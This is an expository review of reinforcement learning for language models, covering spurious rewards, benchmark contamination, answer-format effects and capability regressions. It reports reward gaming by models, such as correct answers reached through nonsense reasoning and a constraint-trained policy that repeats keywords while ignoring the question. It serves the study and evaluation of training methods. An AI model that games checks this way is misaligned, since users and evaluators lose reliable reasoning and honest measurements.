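In 2026, Ritter and colleagues reported that their training method, OAPL, improved pass@k for k from 1 to 256. In OAPL, the policy learns from solutions written by an older copy of itself, and a penalty keeps it close to that copy. They found that the variety of outputs did not collapse and that OAPL could outperform GRPO on recent competition problems, including AIME 2025. The comparison with GRPO uses only ten samples per problem and the best accuracy from each run, so it is weaker evidence about large k. Still, it suggests the loss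 of variety depends partly on the training method. Another 2026 paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, typically from easy to hard.

The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty helps explain the dispute. This policy reweights the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β). With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 485 million if β is 0.05. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the policy would solve it 99.8% of the time. In one sense, as Yue and colleagues say, this only concentrates probability on solutions the reference model could already produce. But the reference model would almost certainly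 fail to solve that problem in 1,000 attempts, so most users would reasonably call the result a new ability.

The same formula implies that the ideal policy raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem the reference model has any chance of solving. If the two problems in the example were part of the training set, the fall in pass@8 would therefore be an avoidable fault of practical training. One likely cause is that the policy samples too few solutions. If it solves a problem one time in eight and writes eight solutions, all eight are wrong about a third of the time, and GRPO then gets no learning signal from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems may make the rare correct solution even rarer.

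The evidence suggests that standard methods often narrow the policy, but that this is not inevitable. It is still unclear how much new ability reinforcement learning can add, especially since no benchmark can distinguish a solution the base model cannot produce from one it produces extremely rarely.

The value of k that matters depends on how people will use the model. A user who asks once and takes the answer needs a high pass@1. Larger values matter if a verifier or some other method can pick out the correct answer, or if researchers plan further training, which needs some correct solutions to learn from. Cobbe and colleagues stopped fine-tuning after two passes over the training data because their verifier had to learn from a varied set of solutions.

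### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

The check compares only the final answer with the key, not the reasoning. A policy could double Natalia's 48 clips to get 96, subtract the 24 from May and arrive at 72. The calculation makes no sense, but the answer is correct, so the policy earns the full reward and PPO makes this reasoning more likely. Cobbe and colleagues found that some of their models' solutions reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and they trained their verifier with these solutions labeled as correct.

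VinePPO does not fix this, because it estimates a step's value as the chance of ending with the correct answer, so a faulty step that usually leads to the correct answer gets a high value. Higher accuracy on these tasks does not guarantee that the explanations are reliable, which matters if the model will act as a tutor or a reader has to check its work. The format also excludes proofs and any other problem without a short, unique answer.

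One way to check the reasoning is to have a person or model grade each step, but this reintroduces a grader that can make mistakes. Another is to have the policy write proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* describes one such benchmark, MiniF2F, which has 488 competition problems that people translated into formal statements. A formal proof is much harder to fake than a final answer, although the check is only as good as the translation.

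### Use with current models

GSM8K became easy much sooner than its creators' figures suggested. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned GPT-3 models and estimated that 80% accuracy would take a model with 10^16 parameters. They called the calculation naive, and it assumed that researchers would keep training on the same 7,500 problems. In 2023, *TinyGSM* reported more than 80% with small models, mainly by training them on a large set of problems with Python solutions, all written by GPT-3.5. Training on this data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a separate verifier that chose among its solutions raised accuracy above 80%.

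The leading models of 2026 solve nearly all the problems in GSM8K, MATH and AIME, so their scores are too close to rank them. These problem sets are still useful for studying how small models learn. A model with about one billion parameters can still improve a lot on GSM8K, and one with seven billion can still improve on MATH. Ritter and colleagues used AIME 2025 to compare training methods in 2026. A good choice for such experiments is a set where the starting model solves some problems but not most, because the model then earns enough reward to learn and a better training method can produce a noticeably higher score.

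## Contamination and misleading gains on mathematics benchmarks

Accuracy on problems with an answer key can rise without any improvement in reasoning. The policy may learn the answer format, or it may start to use a method it already knew more consistently. If its pretraining data contained test problems, which is called contamination, it may also recall their answers. RLHF can make these memorised answers easier to retrieve, which distorts learning curves. Contamination alone does not make a score rise during RLHF, because the model saw the problems before RLHF began.

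### Answer format

Suppose a model works out the right answer to 60% of problems but puts its answer in the format the checker requires in only 70% of its responses. If correctness and formatting are independent, it scores 42%. Training that only teaches it to format every answer correctly would raise its score by 18 points, to 60%, without improving its mathematical ability.

Researchers can detect this by scoring the same responses under two rules. A strict rule accepts only answers in the trained format, while a lenient rule also accepts correct final answers written in other ways. In the example, the strict score rises by 18 points and the lenient score stays at 60%. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes another 2026 study in which strict accuracy rose far more than lenient accuracy during reinforcement learning. In that study, training mainly strengthened internal features related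 to formatting, such as the marks around an answer. The paper also cites Xiaomi's language model team, who observed that the first steps of training mostly taught their model to suit the program that extracts answers. A steep rise at the start of a learning curve is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

Lenient scoring rules also cause errors. A small, informal experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model compared three rules on the same 500 responses to GSM8K problems. A language model that read the responses judged 28% of them correct. Searching for the right number anywhere in the response gave 38%, because the number sometimes appeared in the working of a wrong solution. Taking the last number gave 27%, and accepting only answers inside the requested tags gave 9%.

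Another run in the same experiment rewarded the model for using the tags, whether or not its answer was correct. Tag use rose from 44% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%. This result is only suggestive, because the experiment had one run per setting and 100 training problems.

The prompt can also make the starting score too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Base models have not been through the later training that uses this template. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it already had without the template.

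### Spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much accuracy would rise if the reward contained little or no information about which answers were correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with one of these:

- The random reward gives each response 1 or 0 by a coin toss.
- The incorrect reward gives 1 only to responses that match a particular wrong answer. To find plausible wrong answers, the researchers took the model's own most common answer to each problem and kept the problems where it was wrong.
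- The format reward gives 1 to any response with something inside `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that the model's standard prompt requests for final answers.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Incorrect | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and even random rewards raised its score to about 71%. But Llama and OLMo models barely improved with the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that use very little supervision, one of which trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the other families.

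Their explanation is that training brought out a method the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of these responses and in 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) With the random reward, the share of responses with code eventually reached 95.6%.

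If each method had kept its original accuracy, this shift would have raised the overall score to 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. The calculation is crude because the model may have used code on easier problems, but a test without any training supports the explanation. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin each response with a sentence announcing that it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence reduced accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

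Factors other than code also contribute. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the reward for incorrect answers raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. They suggest that training may also have reduced repetition, and that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

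It is less obvious how a coin toss could favour any method at all. Its pushes up and down should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the desired direction. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 and a clipping limit of 20%:

1. The lower limit is 0.68. If the token's probability falls below this, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up.
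2. The upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never blocks pushes up.
3. The token's probability therefore tends to rise, even though the rewards are random.

For a token that starts with a probability of 0.5, the clipping limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The probability can reach both, so the two effects roughly cancel. Random rewards should therefore strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

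Changing the prompt can produce almost as large a gain. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% (presumably percentage points) compared with its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined the claims of several such papers, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. This comparison takes little compute, and without it a reader cannot tell whether training improved the model or made up for a poor prompt.

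### Evidence of memorised problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From these words alone, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which is about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

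The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the last 40% of a problem from the first 60%.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a school competition | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |

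Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were new, the rates were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. This is strong evidence of contamination, because a model that is merely good at mathematics could not reconstruct the missing part of so many problems. Llama is a useful control because some endings are easy to guess. For example, it completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text.

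The researchers then repeated the spurious-reward experiment on problems that no model could have seen. For their RandomCalculation dataset, a program builds arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained separately on 700 five-step expressions and 700 ten-step expressions, and kept 300 of each length for testing.

The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is approximately

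r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

For a correct answer of 50, a response of 50.4 earns about 0.80 and a response of 60 earns 0.40.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Rewarding the opposite of the correct score made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 came from memorised answers.

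### How far contamination explains the gains

The arithmetic experiment does not isolate the effect of contamination, because it also changed the problem type, the training data and the scoring. Writing Python may help a model plan a solution to a competition problem, but it helps little with long decimal arithmetic if the model cannot run the code. Random rewards might therefore have failed on RandomCalculation even if MATH-500 had been absent from the pretraining data.

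A better comparison tests the same trained policy on similar problems from before and after the model's training data ends. The 2024 and 2025 AIME problems come close to allowing this. The random, incorrect and format rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by about ten points on the 2024 problems, which the model had partly memorised. On the 2025 problems, Shao and colleagues report changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points for the rewards other than the one for correct answers. This fits the contamination account, but each year has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems, and the two years may differ in difficulty.

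*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of recall inside the trained models. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more confident in the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, while its predictions of the full text got worse. In Llama and OLMo, both kinds of prediction got worse. The researchers also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, and traced the recovered answers mainly to a few middle layers. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests.

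These experiments show where the change takes place, but they are weaker evidence that the model is recalling memorized answers. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question that the model solved by switching to a better method would also count as leaked. They also chose Minerva Math as one of their two main contaminated tests because scores on it changed so much under spurious rewards. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the Minerva Math problems when given the first 60% of the text. The model may have seen the solutions worded differently, but the large change in scores could also have another cause.

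Yan and colleagues found a slight gain on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training helped the model standardise its solutions. This is consistent with format learning, which does not require memorised answers.

Recall and code reasoning are also hard to separate. Some of Qwen's completions of truncated problems included Python code, so the model may have memorised whole solutions containing code. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark problems. It could not have solved the changed problems by recalling final answers, though memorised solution methods could still help.

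Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards outside Qwen, in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Qwen's developers. They also dispute the clipping explanation, because they find that clipping makes a policy more predictable but gives it no meaningful information about which responses are good, and that greater predictability does not by itself improve accuracy. They propose that random rewards do less harm to strong models because strong models write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

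The strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation comes from a more recent paper, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on freshly generated grade-school problems. At the end of ordinary pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the test problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. With a checkpoint from early in the next stage, which used more curated and task-focused text, random rewards produced an average gain of 26.8 points. Half of these eight random-reward runs ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%.

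The model cannot have memorised these problems, but the later stage may well have included many similar ones. The effect also varied widely across twelve checkpoints from that stage, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding ten points at only three checkpoints. This may explain why Shao and colleagues saw almost no effect in OLMo2, since a different checkpoint could have produced a different result.

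Mao and colleagues also tested the proposal that strong models gain because they write fewer wrong responses. They trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same stored responses, with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With the other set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Response quality cannot explain this difference, so something about the starting model must also matter.

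In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the text of every training question with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and mark the answer, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without these instructions, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn new mathematics from questions that contain none, so training must have changed how it used what it already knew. They acknowledge that the change may be as superficial as generating correct responses more reliably.

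Differences in training prompts may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a simplified setting, the effect of spurious rewards depends entirely on the training prompts. Random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's outputs more random and severely damaged its abilities.

Qwen2.5 had almost certainly been trained on much of MATH-500, and this probably contributed a large part of its gains from spurious rewards. The evidence does not support attributing all of these gains to recall, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in their first version, but in a 2026 revision they attribute the effect to clipping and write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

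### New and rewritten problems

One remedy is to write new problems that resemble those in an existing benchmark. GSM1k does this for GSM8K, while GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. If a model does much worse on the new version, it probably relied on having seen the old one. This inference holds only if the two versions are equally difficult, which is easier to ensure with templates than with newly written problems.

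Changing only the numbers in a problem can fail to reveal that a model's choice of method depends on familiar wording. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers changed, but Shao and colleagues found that it stopped writing code when they retold the same problems with a different story.

Contests held after a model's training data ends offer harder problems than GSM8K and its variants. MathArena, for instance, tests models on competitions soon after they take place. These problems are unlikely to be in the pretraining data, although a new problem can resemble an old one. The main drawback is that each contest has few problems. If a model solves half of 30 AIME problems, its score has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With the 100 problems in LiveMathBench, the standard error is still about five points. Combining several contests reduces the error, but a small gain from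 training can still go undetected.

Whether a contest is new depends on when the model was trained. AIME 2025 was new for Qwen2.5, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the problems and many published solutions. A researcher who switches to a newer starting model may therefore need a newer test.

Generated problems avoid both drawbacks, because a program can produce as many as needed after the model's release. They are best for checking whether a training method works at all, since researchers can also control the difficulty, for example by adding steps. But they cover only what the program can generate. Progress on random arithmetic is weak evidence of progress in geometry or in finding a method for an unfamiliar problem. The results with OLMo-2 also show that new problems do not rule out gains from random rewards, so even uncontaminated tests need controls for format and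 for skills the model already had.

### Several model families and random-reward controls

Testing a method on several model families guards against conclusions that depend on one model's pretraining, but only if the families differ enough. Replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 would not be enough, because Yan and colleagues found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B. If a method works on Qwen but fails on Llama, the result is hard to interpret. The gain on Qwen may come from memorised problems, or Llama may be too weak at mathematics to benefit.

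The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends control runs with spurious rewards. These runs use the same starting model, prompts and scoring as the real method, so any gain cannot come from information about correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, while training it with random rewards raised the score by 21.4, so only about eight points of the gain depended on information about correct answers.

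A control run with random rewards roughly doubles the compute needed for training, and one such run is not enough. At the OLMo-2 checkpoint where random rewards helped most, only half of the runs showed a large gain. A researcher with a single control run could easily have concluded that random rewards had no effect on that model.

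## Skills the reward does not measure

A policy can really improve at the task it is trained on and get worse at others. The reward depends only on responses to the training prompts, but each update changes parameters that the policy also uses for translation, reading comprehension and coding. If an update damages one of those skills, the reward does not fall, so it gives no signal to correct the damage. Researchers call this a capability regression, or an "alignment tax" when it results from training a model to behave as people want.

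To detect regressions in skills the reward does not measure, researchers choose a fixed set of tests before training. They run these tests on the starting model and on later checkpoints, using the same prompts and settings. They need the starting score because a low final score may only mean that the model never had the skill.

### The losses in InstructGPT

Labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also tested both models on public language datasets. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt. PPO-ptx is a modified form of PPO that they developed to limit drops in these scores.

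| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO caused most of the decline in scores on SQuADv2 and all of it on DROP. On HellaSwag, supervised fine-tuning caused the decline, and PPO reversed a little of it. Someone who compared only GPT-3 and the PPO model would have wrongly attributed the HellaSwag decline to PPO too.

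Some of the measured loss may come from a change in how the model answers. SQuADv2 and DROP score the word overlap between the response and a short reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference is "25 to 44". A correct nine-word sentence containing those three words would score only 0.5 out of 1. HellaSwag is multiple choice, so longer answers should not hurt its score, and PPO did not lower it. But the worked examples showed the model the expected format, so a tendency to answer in full sentences probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Ouyang and colleagues did not separate the effect of answer style from a loss of skill.

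PPO-ptx adds ordinary pretraining text to PPO. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The left-hand term is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the right-hand term, z is a piece of pretraining text, and γ sets how strongly training raises the policy's probability of such text. A γ of 27.8 worked well at every model size. PPO-ptx regained all the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that lost on DROP and translation, with little effect on labellers' preferences.

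The recovery on DROP was much smaller without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. Most of the drop from GPT-3 to the PPO model came from supervised fine-tuning, and PPO-ptx recovered little of it.

A larger KL penalty, though simpler than a pretraining term, did not fully restore scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by raising β to 2.0, 100 times its default, and measuring drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model. The scores probably did not fully recover because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term acts directly on many other kinds of text.

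Mixing in pretraining text also doubled the training time and undid some of PPO's gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, PPO raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, but with PPO-ptx, which adds the pretraining text, the share was 30%. At 175 billion parameters the difference was small, 76% against 71%. A fix for a regression on one task therefore needs to be tested on other tasks too.

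### Instructions that a program can check

InstructGPT did worse on requests with several explicit constraints or an exact length, such as a summary in a set number of sentences. A short program can reliably detect when a response breaks a word limit, which a reward model can easily miss if the response is otherwise good. IFEval, the benchmark from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), uses such programs to check responses. According to the benchmark paper *LIFT* (2026), IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three checkable constraints each, such as a word limit or a required phrase.

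IFEval reports both the share of all constraints that a model follows (instruction-level accuracy) and the share of prompts on which it follows every constraint (prompt-level accuracy). If a model follows each constraint 90% of the time, independently, it will fully satisfy a prompt with three constraints only about 73% of the time. Both scores also have a loose version, which ignores some formatting marks and an opening or closing line, so that a polite introduction does not cause a failure.

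IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, and developers often generate training prompts from the same list. By 2025, some models with just two billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models had learned to follow the listed constraints more than they had learned to follow constraints in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They took the underlying requests from unreleased user conversations and had people check that each constraint made sense for its request.

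Tülu 3 8B, which was trained on constraints like IFEval's, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the 53.5-point gap alone does not prove overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they added more of IFEval's constraints to the training data, IFEval scores rose, while IFBench scores changed much less. One GRPO run raised IFEval from 81.1% to 89.7% but IFBench only from 25.5% to 30.6%. The IFBench gain could be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 300 prompts.

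The policy's performance even depended on the particular numbers in its training prompts. In one experiment, training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. Policies trained on such mismatched ranges scored consistently lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test's own ranges. A policy that had learned to count sentences and stop at the limit should have done equally well with either training range.

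More varied training generalized better. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further kinds of constraint that appear in neither benchmark, widened the ranges of numbers, and put several constraints in each prompt. The table compares the resulting policy with its starting Tülu 3 checkpoint on the same side tests. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
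| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 | −2.3 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 | +0.2 |

The policy trained by Pyatkin and colleagues lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, although they say that the training "slightly harms" other evaluations such as AlpacaEval. In one of their examples, a prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices and requires certain keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted passages. The policy kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the pricing question. The reward checked only the constraints, so training did little to encourage an answer.

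To counter this, the researchers added a reward model. A response that satisfies the constraints gains a point if the reward model scores it above a threshold, and loses half a point otherwise. For a prompt whose constraint is worth one point, a good response that obeys the constraint earns 2, a useless one that obeys it earns 0.5, and one that breaks it earns 0. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFEval score fell back to 86.1 and the IFBench score to 30. That run may have been shorter than the original, so more training might have recovered some of the lost IFBench gain.

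IFBench tests generalisation only while its constraints are unfamiliar to the model. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% in 2025, and open models passed 75% in 2026. Some of this increase is surely real progress, but the constraints are now public. A developer who removes copied test prompts from the training data may still leave in prompts with the same kinds of constraint.

### RLHF at the end of the Rufus-Air pipeline

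One of the open models above 75% is Rufus-Air, which Amazon researchers trained from a public base model with 106 billion parameters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes eight stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. The researchers put RLHF last because its learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and putting it last limits how long the policy trains against that reward. The optimiser is GRPO, and the reward comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model with eight billion parameters.

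Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. HH-RLHF is the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The Skywork model produced the scores in the table, which can be compared only within a row because they have no common zero point.

| Dataset | Examples kept after filtering | Average score, preferred and rejected | Average tokens, preferred and rejected |
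|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 of 84,402 | 17.1 and 12.1 | 1,055 and 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 of 38,459 | 9.6 and 3.0 | 439 and 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 of 112,052 | −4.2 and −8.4 | 79 and 73 |

Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably degraded other skills, especially coding and instruction following. Training on HelpSteer3 raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers attribute this to prompts that the reward model could not score reliably. They also excluded prompts about tool use and complex instructions from this stage because the reward model could not verify that a response met all the requirements. They do not report how large any of these declines were.

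The final run used the HH-RLHF prompts left after removing examples with missing, empty or degenerate responses. This filtering helped, which is a little surprising because training used only the prompts. Presumably many of the removed prompts were themselves defective. The run also applied a linear length penalty, which lowers positive scores for overlong responses and leaves negative scores unchanged.

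| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The Arena-Hard gains are large, and the judge for that test, Claude Sonnet 4, was not used in the reward. The small changes on the other tests are well within the noise. In Chang and colleagues' main evaluation, the final model scored 76.9% on IFBench instead of 80.7%, so the score changed more between evaluation runs than it did with RLHF.

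These side tests do not include coding, the skill that declined most visibly in the trial with unfiltered prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the model scored 67.8% after the coding-agent stage and 65.6% at the end of the pipeline. The search-agent stage and RLHF both came in between, and no measurement separates their effects, so the difference could come from either stage or from noise. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding-agent test, rose from 40.2% to 42.7% over the same two stages. RLHF probably did little damage to coding, but the evidence is indirect.

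Rufus-Air's creative writing result also looks less impressive next to that of the original developer's version of the same base model. Rufus-Air scored 53.0% even after RLHF, while the developer's version scored 60.3%. The earlier training stages may have reduced Rufus-Air's writing skill, in which case RLHF recovered only part of the loss. The published results don't show whether this happened, because they include no creative writing score from before the search-agent stage.

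### Gains on newer benchmarks

Training can also improve results on tests it did not target. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks in which it had to change a code repository or produce something in a command-line environment. For repository tasks, hidden tests check both the requested change and the software's existing behaviour:

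reward = share of requested checks passed, or 0 if any test of existing behaviour fails

A solution that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature scores 0. The reward therefore penalises regressions in the software, but not a decline in the model's other skills.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six benchmarks. They had collected all the training tasks before four of these came out.

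| Benchmark | Newer than the training tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| DeepSWE | Yes | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Yes | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Yes | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Yes | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

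Several of the intervals include zero, but every estimated gain is positive. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the four newer benchmarks amount to three independent sets of tasks. The improvement pooled over those three sets is statistically significant (p = 0.004).

The newer benchmarks did not exist when the training tasks were chosen, so nobody could have copied tasks from them or chosen training tasks to suit them. The design therefore supports the claim that the model learned something that works on new coding problems. It is weaker evidence of broad transfer, because the newer benchmarks still resemble the training tasks. DeepSWE tasks, like the training tasks, require changes to existing repositories. SWE-Marathon differs most from training, since its tasks require building complete systems, which can take hours, and the model runs with different tools and prompts.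 However, it has only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before training and five after.

The results also come from a single training run, and most were evaluated only once. When the researchers ran the original model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5% instead of the published 31.0%. The experiment had no control run on ordinary coding tasks, so it cannot show that the expert-written tasks caused the gains. The researchers' employer, Surge AI, built those tasks and has a commercial interest in whether they did. The researchers tested only coding, so they would not have noticed a loss in translation, chat or factual knowledge.

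### Reading a mixed result

Averaging all the test scores can hide a loss in skills the reward does not measure. In the table of Pyatkin and colleagues' results, the average of the six tests rises from 60.3 to 62.8, so training appears to have improved the policy overall. But the reward targeted two of those tests, IFEval and IFBench, and the average of the other four falls from 63.8 to 60.0, almost entirely because of AlpacaEval. Reporting the targeted tests separately from the others, or listing the largest fall on any test, makes the loss visible.

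An average also depends on which tests are in it and how each is scaled. Huang, Cheng and colleagues average six chat scores, two of which come from the same benchmark, AlpacaEval. Another, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100 while the rest run from 0 to 100, so it can move the average more. For Qwen-3-8B, three of their training methods average 67.1 (a rubric reward), 67.0 (a pairwise reward) and 67.0 (a pairwise reward with criticism). The last is the lowest by a tiny margin but becomes the highest if WildBench is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so these averages cannot rank the three methods.

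Before interpreting a fall on a side test, researchers need to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Chang and colleagues ran the same checkpoint on AIME 2025 more than once and got scores that differed by 4.6 points, so they rightly did not treat a later fall of 2.8 points as a loss of skill. But a test this noisy could also miss a real loss of that size. An unchanged AIME score is therefore weak evidence that the model kept its mathematical skill, and a larger set of problems would be a better side test.

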